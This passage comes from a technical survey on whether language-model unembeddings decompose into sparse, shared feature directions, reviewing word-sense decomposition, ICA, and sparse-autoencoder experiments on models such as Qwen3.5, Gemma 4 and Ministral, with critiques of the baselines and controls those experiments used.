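Of seven other tasks, SPINE's vectors beat the original GloVe vectors on six and the original word2vec vectors on three. With 2,000 or more units, the directions became easier to interpret, but performance fell severely. Subramanian and colleagues note that giving each word its own unit, so that words share none, would be highly interpretable but much less useful.

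### Senses and attributes

Words with several meanings gave sparse sums a different motivation. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, start from a simple model of text in which a vector c represents the current topic and drifts slowly as the text goes on. The probability of a word is

P(w|c) ∝ exp(c · v_w)

This is the softmax readout of a language model, with c in place of the hidden state and the word's vector v_w in place of the unembedding.

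They prove that in this model, the vector of a word with two senses is approximately the average of the vectors the senses would have as separate words, weighted by how often each sense occurs. To check this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into single made-up words and trained vectors for them. With ten merged pairs, the GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted vectors. With 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, the average similarity was 0.77.

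The senses of "tie" can't be recovered from its vector alone, because infinitely many sums of directions equal that vector. Arora and colleagues therefore decomposed all the words together, so that the clothing sense of "tie" would use the same direction as "blouse". They chose about 2,000 directions for 300-dimensional vectors and allowed each word at most five. With a vocabulary of roughly 67,000 words, each direction was used by at most about 170 words on average. Five directions per word is much closer to the claim about unembeddings than Faruqui and colleagues' 270.

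The five directions for "tie" had these nearest words:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The last direction is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues report that the last one or two are often wrong. Raising k above five added more mistaken directions along with real senses. When they repeated the procedure from different random starting points, a large fraction of the directions reappeared almost unchanged, which suggests that one dictionary fits the vectors better than others. Most coefficients were positive, although nothing constrained their sign. Arora and colleagues dropped about 100 directions as meaningless because they were used for a great many words or had no words close to them. Dropping such directions from unembeddings would be risky, because a direction without a clear meaning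 can still change the logits.

To compare the algorithm with people, they took 200 words with 704 senses between them and described each sense by eight related words. The algorithm was given a word and 20 descriptions, some of them belonging to other words, and had to pick out the right ones. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Random choices would be correct about 18% of the time. Graduate students took the same test, and the algorithm did about as well as the non-native English speakers among them. The algorithm used the word's own vector as well as the 2,000 directions, which are too coarse to tell every sense apart, so the directions account for only part of its performance.

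The senses of a word are alternatives, whereas "cats" is both an animal and a plural every time it occurs. Suppose the clothing sense of "tie" would have a logit of 6 in some context and the sporting sense a logit of 0, if each had its own token. A single token for both should have their combined probability, which requires a logit of log(e⁶ + e⁰), or just over 6. Averaging the two senses' unembedding vectors gives 3. Adding them gives 6, but if the sporting sense had a logit of −4, the sum would be 2, while the correct logit would still be just over 6. Adding logits works when a token's probability is a product over its attributes, but the probability of "tie" is a sum over its senses. Building the unembedding of "tie" from its sense vectors is therefore less useful for next-token prediction than building that of "cats" from animal and plural vectors.

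Later decompositions of word vectors contain both kinds of sum. In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied sparse coding with non-negative coefficients to GloVe vectors. The vector for "apple" includes a technology direction and a fruit direction, while "won" combines match, award and sports directions with one for the past tense. Adding four times the female direction to "king" gave a vector whose nearest word was "queen". They found no interpretation for just under 10% of the directions. Several directions often had similar meanings, so a single property could be spread over more than one direction, and they had to group similar directions to get reliable results.

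Even a direction with a clear name can have a puzzling coefficient. *Word Equations* (2020) names its directions after words and grammatical categories. Its sum for "reefs" sensibly includes 0.68 of "islands", 0.35 of plural noun and 0.25 of "rocks". But it also includes 0.28 of verb, and the sum for "carbon" includes −0.21 of noun, although both words are mainly nouns. For "carbon", the likely reason is that its largest term, "nitrogen", already includes a good deal of noun. The other coefficients then correct the total, so we can't read each one as a property of the word.

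### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a rival method that finds recognisable directions without a large dictionary. It first rescales the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a step called *whitening*. It then rotates the axes to make the coordinates as independent of each other as possible. In practice, this means finding the rotation that makes the coordinates' distributions least like a normal distribution, because mixtures of independent quantities tend towards normal.

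ICA gives at most d directions, and weighted sums of them reproduce every vector exactly. All of a vector's coefficients can be non-zero, but Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, found that a few often dominate. "Ferrari", for example, has large coefficients on a car axis and an Italian axis. When they kept only each word's largest coefficients, ICA preserved performance on analogies and word similarity better on average than other rotations of the whitened vectors. In an automatic version of word intrusion, where higher scores mean an axis's top words are more consistent, ICA scored 1.57 and principal component analysis scored 1.13.

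They also applied ICA separately to word vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, then used translations to match the axes across languages. Many axes had a clear counterpart in every language, including those for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. Principal components matched much less well. Since the vectors came from separate bodies of text, an accident of one training run can't explain the agreement.

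The match is far from complete. Yamagiwa and colleagues used the aligned axes to translate English words into five other European languages. The top answer was right 19% of the time on one collection of vectors and 43% on another. Principal components reached 1% and 2%, while a linear map trained on translation pairs reached 85% and 79%.

One of their checks is relevant here because a model's predictions don't determine the basis of its unembeddings. They applied a random rotation and rescaling to each language's vectors. Accuracy with ICA fell only from 19.5% to 18.6% on the first collection, because whitening undoes any such change up to a rotation. The accuracy of a supervised method that could only rotate the vectors fell from 85% to 19%. Unlike an SAE, ICA should therefore find the same components of W_U in any basis.

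A drawback of ICA is that it finds at most d directions in a d-dimensional space, so it can't give every feature its own direction if a model has more features than dimensions. Sparse coding might, because it can learn more than d directions.

### Sparsity in token embeddings

Deng and colleagues asked how sparse the sums are in language models. Counting non-zero coefficients was unreliable because it overestimated the true number on artificial data. They preferred a *normalised loss*, which divides the average sparse coding loss over the tokens by λ times the average largest coefficient.

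If the fit is exact, the loss equals the penalty, and the normalised loss is the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest. Three equal coefficients give 3, and coefficients of 2, 1 and 1 give 2. Any residual increases the normalised loss. For "cats" in the toy example, the loss is 0.02 for the residual plus 0.56 for the penalty, and dividing by 0.2 × 1.9 gives 1.53. The strongest feature contributes 1 to this total, a second feature contributes about half, and the residual adds a small amount.

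Deng and colleagues tested this measure on artificial 256-dimensional vectors built from 1,024 random directions. Each direction had a small probability of appearing in a vector, with a strength between 0 and 1. The learned dictionary had twice as many directions, 2,048. The normalised loss closely followed the true sparsity up to about 20 active features, then levelled off. It also distinguished sparse data from three kinds of data without sparse features: normal noise, noise with heavy-tailed lengths, and vectors with random entries of +1 and −1. These results held when the noise level and dictionary size changed. With only 64 dimensions, however, data with 20 active features became hard to distinguish from the non-sparse kinds. They also warn that sparse data begins to resemble normal noise when there are far more features than dimensions.

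They then decomposed the token embeddings of four small BERT models, three TinyStories models (trained on simple children's stories) and models from the GPT-Neo and GPT-2 families. Each dictionary had 8d directions, which is 6,144 for the smallest GPT-2, with its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The sums explained over 90% of the variance in every model. The normalised loss was far below its value for a standard Gaussian (independent normal noise with equal variance in every direction) and within the range where the method had worked on artificial data. The loss rose with model width, but more slowly than the width itself.

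A low normalised loss doesn't guarantee a small k. For example, a sum with one coefficient of 1 and forty of 0.1 has 41 terms, but its coefficients add up to only five times the largest. Without knowing the number of terms, we can't compare the 90% with what sparse sums achieve on noise.

Some directions look meaningful. In GPT-2, the three largest terms for "season" are directions for television and radio shows, the seasons of the year, and lengths of time. But 19 of the 20 top tokens for the television and radio direction are forms or fragments of "episode", "season" and "podcast", such as "Episode", "isode" and "odcast", so a direction can have many top tokens while connecting only a few words.

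### Is a standard Gaussian a fair control?

A standard Gaussian is close to the weakest baseline available. The normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given mean and variance, and Heap and colleagues speculate that this makes Gaussian vectors the hardest for SAEs to reconstruct. Outperforming this baseline shows that token embeddings have some structure, but not that the structure consists of sparse features.

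Uneven variance would be enough to lower the normalised loss, even if the vectors had no features. If 768-dimensional embeddings were pure normal noise with all their variance along 20 directions, each could be written exactly as a sum of at most 20 terms. The absolute values of the coefficients would add up to about 16 on average and the largest would average about 2.2, so the normalised loss would be about 7. For noise spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, the same calculation gives about 180. A trained dictionary would lower both figures, but the gap between them comes entirely from how the variance is spread.

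Real embeddings are less extreme than this, but all three of Deng and colleagues' non-sparse data sets have equal variance in every direction, so none of them tests this explanation. Testing it would require a control data set of noise with the same covariance as the embeddings.

ICA provides indirect evidence that embeddings would beat that control too. Whitening removes all differences in variance, and whitened normal noise has the same distribution in every direction, so it has no special axes for ICA to find. Yamagiwa and colleagues found axes in real word vectors that were far from normally distributed and matched across languages, which uneven variance can't explain. We don't know how much of Deng and colleagues' gap would remain with that control, but Heap and colleagues' comparison of GloVe with noise suggests that it would shrink.

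### From word vectors to unembeddings

GPT-2 and BERT each use one matrix for both input embeddings and unembeddings, so Deng and colleagues' results about these models' embeddings also apply to their unembeddings. The results don't carry over to models with separate matrices.

Word vectors are a less reliable guide to a language model's unembeddings. Word2vec and GloVe ignore the order of neighbouring words, which favours directions for topics such as clothing or sport. A next-token predictor has to give "Francisco" a high logit after "San", but not "San" a high logit after "Francisco". It also has to choose between singular and plural, between "cat" and "Cat", and between whole words and fragments. Its unembeddings may need many directions for grammar and spelling, which these studies had little chance of finding because they used vocabularies of common whole words.

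Model size also matters, because a dictionary of 8d directions is about 12% of the vocabulary size for the smallest GPT-2 but 25% for Ministral-3-8B, where it would have 32,768 directions. Only tests on larger models can show whether they need proportionally more directions.

None of this work tested whether the models relied on the directions. Classifying news articles with sparse word vectors shows only that the vectors retain useful information. Deng and colleagues could have run a replacement test on GPT-2, but they measured only how well the sums fit.

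## How well do sparse dictionaries reconstruct the unembeddings of current models?

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He and colleagues run the replacement test on larger models than Deng and colleagues used. They train SAEs on the unembeddings of eight open models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters: three Qwen3.5 models, two Gemma 4 models, Ministral-3-8B, and two DeepSeek-R1 "distilled" models, which are a Qwen model and a Llama model retrained for reasoning. The SAEs explain 83% to 89% of the variance. This is weaker support for the claim than it sounds, because two of the dictionaries have at least as many directions as the model has tokens.

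### Training the dictionaries

The SAEs use the method described earlier. In the main experiments, k is 256 and the dictionary has 32 times as many directions as the model has dimensions.

The directions are initialized from rows of W_U. Half of the rows sampled in training are drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and half in proportion to how often the model ranks a token among its top eight predictions on English Wikipedia text, so common English tokens get extra weight.

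The penalty for errors in the top token's logit is the squared relative error

((h · r_t) / (h · w_t))²

averaged over hidden states from the same text, where t is the token with the highest logit. In a pilot run on Qwen3.5-9B, He and colleagues raised the weight of this penalty late in training. Errors on selected logits fell, but the explained variance stayed the same.

### Splitting a logit difference

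For two tokens A and B, the average row cancels, and the difference between their logits is

logit_A − logit_B = Σ (α(A,f) − α(B,f)) (d_f · h) + (r_A − r_B) · h

This equation is exact because it includes the residuals. The practical question is how small the last term is.

After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B gives "bug" a logit 20.37 higher than "insect". The feature terms add up to 20.43 and the residual contributes −0.06. The largest terms come from directions for software faults, including one with "defect", "flaw" and "fault" among its top tokens and another with "crash", "bug" and "panic".

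After "The child watched a tiny crawling", the model's logit for "bug" is 7.7 higher than its logit for "error", and directions for mosquitoes and bees contribute to the difference. The feature terms add up to only 6.2. The unembedding of "bug" and its coefficients are the same in both cases, so only the projections d_f · h have changed.

The method separates spelling from meaning better than a search for similar rows does. The rows closest to the difference between "bug" and "insect" are mostly variants such as "Bug", "bugs" and "BUG". Words related to the software sense, such as "debug" and "glitch", rank lower, with about half the similarity. But 3 of the 11 directions in the two examples just group single letters.

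These sums also have many more terms than "animal plus plural plus a few more". In a typical logit difference in Qwen3.5-2B, it takes 76 features to account for 80% of the total size of the terms. Across the six models without Gemma's flattening curve, the number ranges from 65 to 107.

### Accuracy on logit differences

He and colleagues tested the same six models on 8,009 logit differences. Some are between the top token and either the runner-up or the vocabulary average on web text, and others are between tokens chosen in advance, such as "red" and "blue" after a note that a password has changed from blue to red. A difference counts as *covered* if the feature terms favour the right token and their sum differs from the true value by less than half of that value.

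| Method | Median relative error | Mean error in logits | Right token favoured | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 10.1% | 0.69 | 92.6% | 76.5% |
| Weighted sum of 128 nearby rows | 28.9% | 1.97 | 85.8% | 62.6% |
| Dictionary of 65,536 cluster centres, k = 256 | 36.4% | 2.62 | 83.9% | 58.8% |
| 256 principal components | 75.4% | 5.74 | 77.8% | 25.2% |

Coverage ranges from 71.6% for the Qwen-based R1 model to 81.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. In each model, the SAE beats the best of six simpler methods by 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points.

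Coverage varies widely around the average, from 23% for the closest token pairs to 97% for the most distant, because the mean error is about 0.7 logits whether the two tokens are close or far apart. In a separate test on the Qwen3.5 and Gemma models, the feature terms always ranked the top token above the vocabulary average. They ranked it above the runner-up, the comparison that matters most for what the model writes, only 82% of the time.

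The SAE's advantage over principal components doesn't show that the unembedding matrix has sparse structure, because sparse sums have the same advantage on noise. The dictionary of cluster centres is a fairer comparison because it can also choose different directions for each token. On Qwen3.5-2B, the SAE still reconstructed the unembeddings better than that dictionary when both had the same m and k.

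He et al. also ran two controls that keep the directions but scramble the coefficients. One gives each token another token's coefficients, and the other assigns each token's coefficients to random directions. Coverage on the Qwen3.5 and Gemma models fell from between 67% and 78% to below 10%. This confirms that the match between tokens and directions matters, but it doesn't test whether tokens share directions. If every token had a private direction, swapping coefficients would still give each token the wrong unembedding, and coverage would also collapse.

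### Dictionaries as large as the vocabulary

To judge the explained variance, we need to compare m with V, and compare the fit with what sparse sums achieve on noise. According to the models' published configurations, the vocabularies contain about 248,000 tokens for Qwen3.5, 262,000 for Gemma 4, 152,000 for the Qwen-based R1 model and 128,256 for the Llama-based one. We calculated the noise columns in the table by applying the earlier formula and ceiling to each width, with k = 256.

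| Model | Width d | Directions m | m as share of V | Explained variance | Noise, coordinate axes | Noise, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1,024 | 32,768 | 13% | 88% | 72% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 1,536 | 49,152 | 19% | 83% | 59% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2,048 | 65,536 | 26% | 85% | 50% | 90% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2,560 | 81,920 | 31% | 83% | 44% | 84% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,584 | 114,688 | 75% | 84% | 35% | 74% |
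| Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 53% | 86% | 32% | 70% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 100% | 89% | 32% | 70% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 102% | 89% | 32% | 70% |

Ministral's dictionary has exactly one direction per token, and the dictionary for the Llama-based R1 model has 2,816 more directions than the model has tokens. Either dictionary could store every row of the unembedding matrix as its own direction, and training starts from rows of that matrix. These models' scores are the two highest in the table, but they are not evidence that a few shared directions are enough to reconstruct the unembeddings.

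We also cannot infer sharing from how many tokens use each direction. If each of Ministral's 131,072 tokens uses 256 of the 131,072 directions, then an average of 256 tokens use each direction, and the same would be true for a random matrix.

The explained variance is below the ceiling for noise in the four narrower models and above it in the four wider ones, but the ceiling applies only to dictionaries that were not fitted to the rows they reconstruct. If the dictionary for Qwen3.5-9B stored 131,072 rows of a noise matrix exactly and reconstructed the other 117,000 or so at the 70% ceiling, it would explain about 86% of the variance, the same as the real SAE on the real matrix. An actual SAE would probably do much worse on noise, because training isn't guaranteed to find the best 256 directions for each row. But the explained variance alone can't rule out noise for any of the eight models.

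The smaller dictionaries are better evidence. One SAE for Qwen3.5-2B had 32,768 directions, about 13% of the vocabulary size, and used 64 per token. It explained 68% of the variance, although about half of its directions were never active on the rows tested. If the rows were evenly spread noise, a dictionary of that size would explain about 52% by storing as many rows as it could and reconstructing the rest at the ceiling. For Ministral, a dictionary with half as many directions as tokens, using 128 per token, explained 81%, compared with 72% for noise by the same calculation. Both matrices must therefore have some structure that evenly spread noise lacks.

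That structure may not be shared features, since uneven variance or clusters of near-duplicate tokens could also raise the fit. He et al. don't compare against a random matrix, whether plain noise or noise with the covariance of W_U, and they don't test the dictionaries on tokens held out from training. Based on their figures, training an SAE on a control matrix would take roughly 6 to 12 hours on one GPU.

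Another control that takes little compute is an SAE with fixed random directions. On hidden states of Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues found that such an SAE explained 58% of the variance, much less than an ordinary SAE did. We don't know how large the gap would be for unembeddings. He and colleagues warn in the notes to their released dictionaries that high explained variance alone doesn't justify claims about features.

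### Putting the reconstructed matrix into the model

The replacement test depends less on the choice of measure because it checks the model's actual predictions. The next table compares the main dictionary (k = 256) with a smaller one (k = 128) that has half as many directions, or a quarter as many for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Model | Explained variance, k = 128 | Top token kept, k = 128 | Explained variance, k = 256 | Top token kept, k = 256 |
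|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 76% | 84% | 88% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 71% | 86% | 85% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62% | 85% | 86% | 90% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 81% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71% | 70% | 84% | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80% | 73% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 69% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 71% | 62% | 83% | 33% |

Even the best reconstruction changes the top token on about one hidden state in ten. On 10,000 passages of ordinary web text per model, the Qwen3.5 reconstructions kept the original model's top token 82% to 84% of the time. When that token led by at least 2 logits, these reconstructions kept it at least 97% of the time, so most of the changes happened when its lead was small.

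The results for Qwen3.5-9B are encouraging for the claim that models build token unembeddings from shared feature directions. Its smaller dictionary has 32,768 directions for about 248,000 tokens and explains only 62% of the variance, yet it keeps the top token on 85% of hidden states. For Qwen3.5-2B, an even smaller dictionary with k = 32 kept the top token 77% of the time. About 10,000 of its directions were active on the rows tested, equal to 4% of the vocabulary size.

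A dictionary that explains more of the variance in the unembeddings doesn't always preserve the model's predictions better. In Gemma-4-E2B, moving to the larger dictionary raised the explained variance from 71% to 83%, but the share of hidden states that kept their top token fell from 62% to 33%. Gemma's flattening curve can't be the cause, because it doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. Ministral and the Llama-based R1 model both have 89% of their variance explained, but one keeps its top token on 90% of hidden states and the other on 75%.

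He and colleagues don't establish why this happens. One possible reason is that the errors lie along directions in which hidden states are large. Suppose hidden states are 30 times as large along one direction as along any other. If just 1% of the squared residual lies along that direction, that 1% contributes about nine times as much squared logit error as the other 99%.

A large vocabulary may also make it more likely that reconstruction errors change the top token. If the errors in 262,000 logits were independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the largest would usually be about 4.5. An error that large could move a token from well below the top into first place. The extra penalty in training doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the top token's logit and not to other logits that the reconstruction raises.

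The many small coefficients matter for reconstruction. When He and colleagues kept only the 128 largest coefficients for each token in the Gemma-4-E4B dictionary trained with k = 256, the explained variance fell from 83% to 57%, and the share of top tokens kept fell from 74% to 4%. An SAE trained with k = 128 and half as many directions kept 67% of top tokens. Allowing 384 coefficients instead of 256 also made the fit worse. A token's feature set therefore depends on the k used in training and isn't a fixed list ranked by coefficient size.

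### Cities, weekdays and translations

The most direct evidence that the directions have meaning comes from individual unembeddings in Ministral, where He and colleagues examined 19 cities, including Paris, Munich, Osaka and Cairo. A direction for major cities was among the three strongest features in 16 of them. A direction for the right country was among the four strongest in 17, and a direction for a different country was never among the four strongest. The unembedding of "Paris" is roughly a major-city direction plus a France direction, plus about 250 smaller terms.

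The names of weekdays and months have a similar but weaker structure. For 12 of the 19 names, the direction for the name's position in the week or year, such as three for "Wednesday", is stronger than the direction for any other number up to twelve. The position direction is the strongest feature for "July" but the 68th strongest for "May", and it is missing for "Monday" and "December".

These examples are informative even though Ministral's dictionary is as large as its vocabulary, because the SAE could have given every city its own direction but used a France direction for more than one city. Getting 17 of 19 countries right is unlikely to be chance. But 19 cities and 19 calendar names that the researchers chose are weak evidence about most of the 131,072 tokens.

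Some directions also connect words with no spelling in common. Ministral's unembedding for "worst" combines a direction for superlatives with one for "bad". Qwen3.5-2B has a single token for the Chinese word 最差 ("worst"), and its unembedding also combines directions for these two meanings. The Chinese word is written with the characters for "most" and "bad", but the English word can't be split into these parts by its spelling.

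Translations provide a larger test. Researchers often multiply an earlier layer's hidden state by W_U to see which token the model favours at that point, a technique called the *logit lens*. Some lenses first apply a linear map, fitted on a body of text, from the earlier layer's state to the final layer's. He and colleagues fitted one such lens on English and another on Chinese, then gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK. From the same hidden state at layer 26, the English lens produced "London" and the Chinese lens produced its translation, 伦敦. The same direction contributed most to both tokens' scores.

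Across 80 prompts, the two lenses often gave different top tokens. When they did, the same direction contributed most to both tokens in 44% of cases on Qwen3.5-9B and about 60% on Ministral. This is good evidence of sharing, because the tokens have different unembeddings and are usually in different scripts. The Qwen dictionary is also one of the small ones, with k = 128 and 13% as many directions as tokens. The tokens also shared other directions. Their full lists of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 on Qwen, and 0.44 without the largest contributors, compared with below 0.10 for unrelated concepts.

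An earlier announcement of the paper by He and colleagues claimed that the same feature dominated on 77 of 80 prompts. The current version reports that this happens on 26% to 75% of prompts, depending on the layer, for the English and Chinese lenses on Qwen. Those figures include prompts on which both lenses chose the same token.

He and colleagues rely on labels for the meaning of directions in general. A language model labeled each direction by describing its top tokens, and one of the researchers checked the 99 labels that appear in a set of figures. The researcher found 85 readable, 66 of which were also relevant to the prediction in question. In a separate check, a model that saw only the top tokens classified 76 of the 99 as coherent.

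These figures need a control because the directions start as rows of W_U. A direction copied from the row for "bug" would have "Bug" and "bugs" among its top tokens before any training. Labelling the untrained dictionary would show how much training adds. The 99 labels also belong to directions with large contributions to chosen examples, so they are not a random sample.

### Telling word senses apart

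He and colleagues also tested whether feature terms reveal which sense of a word fits a context. They used CoarseWSD-20, a set of sentences that each contain one of 20 ambiguous words, labelled with its intended sense. They gave the model each context with a prompt that asks for the ambiguous word, then split that word's logit into feature terms. For each sense, they used training sentences to choose the eight features whose terms were most characteristic of it. They then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose eight terms had the largest total.

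| Information used | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Eight features, chosen with shuffled labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| All feature terms | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| The whole hidden state | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

The Llama-based model has single tokens for only 13 of the 20 words. It also rarely assigned the target word a high probability. The word's median rank was 1,131, compared with 10 for Qwen3.5-9B.

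A handful of features retains most of the information about a word's sense, but that information comes from the hidden state h, since the word's unembedding is the same in every sentence. Each feature term is a fixed multiple of a projection of h, and projections onto random directions can also retain a lot of information about h. The shuffled labels rule out a different problem, that the selection procedure would work even if features and senses were unrelated.

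He and colleagues don't include a comparison with 256 random directions, which would test whether the learned directions are meaningful. On hidden states, such comparisons can show surprisingly small differences. Korznikov and colleagues found that the best single feature for a property, such as the topic of a news story, classified texts with 0.72 accuracy in an ordinary SAE and 0.69 in one with constrained random parts. The "bug" example is more persuasive than the accuracy figures because the directions that respond to insects also have insect words among their top tokens.

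### Removing a direction

If a feature term measures how much a direction contributes to a logit difference, deleting the direction from the hidden state should lower the difference by that amount. He and colleagues deleted the ten directions with the largest terms for each of about 260 logit differences per model. In the six models, the terms accounted for 83% to 93% of the variation in the drops (r² for a line through the origin). For other directions chosen at random, r² was at most 0.06.

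Like pushing h along a direction, this tests the geometry of the dictionary, not whether the model uses it. Suppose q is the difference between the two unembeddings, β_f is the difference between their coefficients for feature f, and each direction d_f has length 1. The predicted drop is then β_f (d_f · h), and the actual drop is (d_f · q)(d_f · h). These are equal when β_f = d_f · q, which holds exactly if the directions are perpendicular to each other and to the residual. The random control is bound to fail because most random directions have a coefficient of zero for both tokens, so their predicted drop is zero.

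In the Qwen3.5 models, the drops were 34% to 69% larger than the terms. A small example shows how this happens. Let w be the sum of two directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so that w = (1.6, 0.8), and let h = (1, 0.5). The logit is 2, and each direction contributes 1. Deleting the first direction from h leaves (0, 0.5) and a logit of 0.4. The drop is 1.6 rather than 1 because the second direction points partly the same way as the first and loses 0.6 of its contribution.

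Directions that support the same token tend to overlap, and the SAE can divide the credit among them in more than one way. We therefore can't read a single term as the effect of one property on the prediction. In the two smaller Qwen3.5 models, He and colleagues traced nearly all the excess to such overlaps.

He and colleagues also tested whether shared directions carry over to new tokens. They found the features common to five swear words and subtracted them from the hidden state. In all 23 cases where Qwen3.5-2B had ranked a swear word outside those five above a given alternative, the subtraction reversed the ranking. The five words therefore share something in W_U with other swear words.

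A full sparse dictionary may not be necessary to find it. A simpler edit subtracts the average unembedding of the five words. With the two edits matched for how much they disturbed the model's other predictions, the SAE's edit worked better on Qwen3.5-2B, by 3 to 9 percentage points, while the simple average worked better on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

### Training again from a different seed

If W_U has one right dictionary, SAEs trained on it from different random seeds should find the same directions, but SAEs trained on hidden states often don't. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,072 directions, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The overlap fell as dictionaries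 grew and as k rose, and it was lower for TopK SAEs, the type used on unembeddings, than for SAEs with an L1 penalty. Many features found in only one SAE were still easy to interpret.

He et al. found the same instability in the W_U of Qwen3.5-2B. They trained three SAEs with different seeds at each of two sizes. The average cosine similarity between matched directions was 0.31 to 0.34 with 65,536 directions and 0.52 to 0.55 with half as many. A random vector's best match among 65,536 others in 2,048 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so the SAEs agree more than they would by chance, but most of their directions are not the same.

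Groups of tokens were more stable. For each side of a contrast such as "bug" against "insect", the researchers collected the top tokens of the features that favoured it most in each of three SAEs. Of the tokens that appeared in two SAEs' lists, 72% to 75% also appeared in the third's. The figure was 43% to 49% for a method based on the nearest rows, and below 2% for unrelated contrasts.

This measure overstates agreement, because tokens on which two SAEs agree are likely to be the easy ones. The complete groups from two SAEs shared only 21% to 24% of their tokens. Data preprocessing also mattered. A dictionary trained with earlier preprocessing recovered only 36% of the tokens that at least two of the three newer dictionaries had found.

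When a feature did change, its tokens were often spread across several features of the other SAE. Up to three of those features together contained a median of 83% to 90% of the original feature's top 12 tokens, compared with 25% for random groups of tokens. The SAEs therefore find fairly similar groups of tokens but divide them among directions differently.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer an explanation based on hidden states. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none. The unstable features differed in every SAE but together spanned much the same subspace. On artificial data whose known features were confined to a few dimensions, the SAEs also found the right subspace but not the features'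 directions within it.

The unstable features in GPT-2 had little effect on predictions, and many responded to spelling, capital letters or punctuation. This instability could be more common in W_U, where many tokens differ only in case, a leading space or a word ending. He and colleagues compared single directions and groups of tokens across seeds, but not the subspaces that groups of directions span. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the matching problem across training checkpoints by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once.

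## Do the directions for known categories add up as the claim requires?

With an SAE, researchers find directions first and name them afterwards. We can instead start from a known category, such as plural nouns or animals, and compute its direction from the unembeddings of words that belong to it. This avoids the instability of learned dictionaries, because anyone who uses the same word list gets the same direction. To test the direction, we check whether it also fits words that weren't on the list.

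### Offsets between word pairs

Some attributes come in contrasting pairs, like "cat" and "cats". If we subtract the first unembedding from the second in many such pairs and average the results, we get an *offset*:

o_plural = average of (w_plural − w_singular)

If the unembedding of every plural noun differs from that of its singular by the same multiple of the plural direction, then adding the offset measured on "cat"/"cats" and "dog"/"dogs" to the unembedding of "horse" gives the unembedding of "horses".

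Real differences also contain a part specific to each word. If these parts are unrelated to one another and the differences are equally long, the average cosine similarity between two differences is the share of their squared length that the offset explains. A cosine of 0.1 means that the offset explains a tenth of that squared length. In 4,096 dimensions, 0.1 is more than six times the typical cosine of two random vectors, so we could easily detect such an offset with enough pairs. But adding it to "horse" would still give a vector far from "horses".

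### The causal inner product

Differences between token unembeddings that are equal or parallel stay that way under any change of basis that preserves the model's predictions. Nearly parallel differences may not stay nearly parallel, because a change of basis can alter the angle between them. To measure how close real differences are to being equal or parallel, researchers have to choose an *inner product*, the rule that defines lengths and angles.

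In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) choose an inner product based on which attributes can vary independently. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of gender and language, so these two attributes are *causally separable*. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not causally separable, because a word can't change in both ways at once. A *causal inner product* is any inner product that makes the directions of causally separable attributes perpendicular.

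Finding one directly would require the directions of a huge number of attributes. Park, Choe and Veitch instead assume that separable attributes are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If we draw a token at random and learn that it is French, for example, this tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. With this assumption, and with as many mutually separable attributes as dimensions, they can express the inner product through Cov, the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. Their choice is

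⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov⁻¹ v

This is the same as whitening W_U, so that it varies equally in every direction, and then using ordinary dot products. The theory leaves d numbers undetermined (4,096 in Llama-2-7B). Park, Choe and Veitch set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for picking a unique value.

### Twenty-seven attributes in Llama 2

They tested 27 attributes on the unembeddings of Llama-2-7B, with between 4 and 63 word pairs for each. For every pair, they computed the attribute's direction from the other pairs and projected the difference between the two held-out words onto it. For comparison, they also projected the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. The held-out pairs aligned much better than the random pairs for 26 of the attributes, including verb endings, plurals, capital letters, capitals of countries and translations. The exception was the relation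 between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

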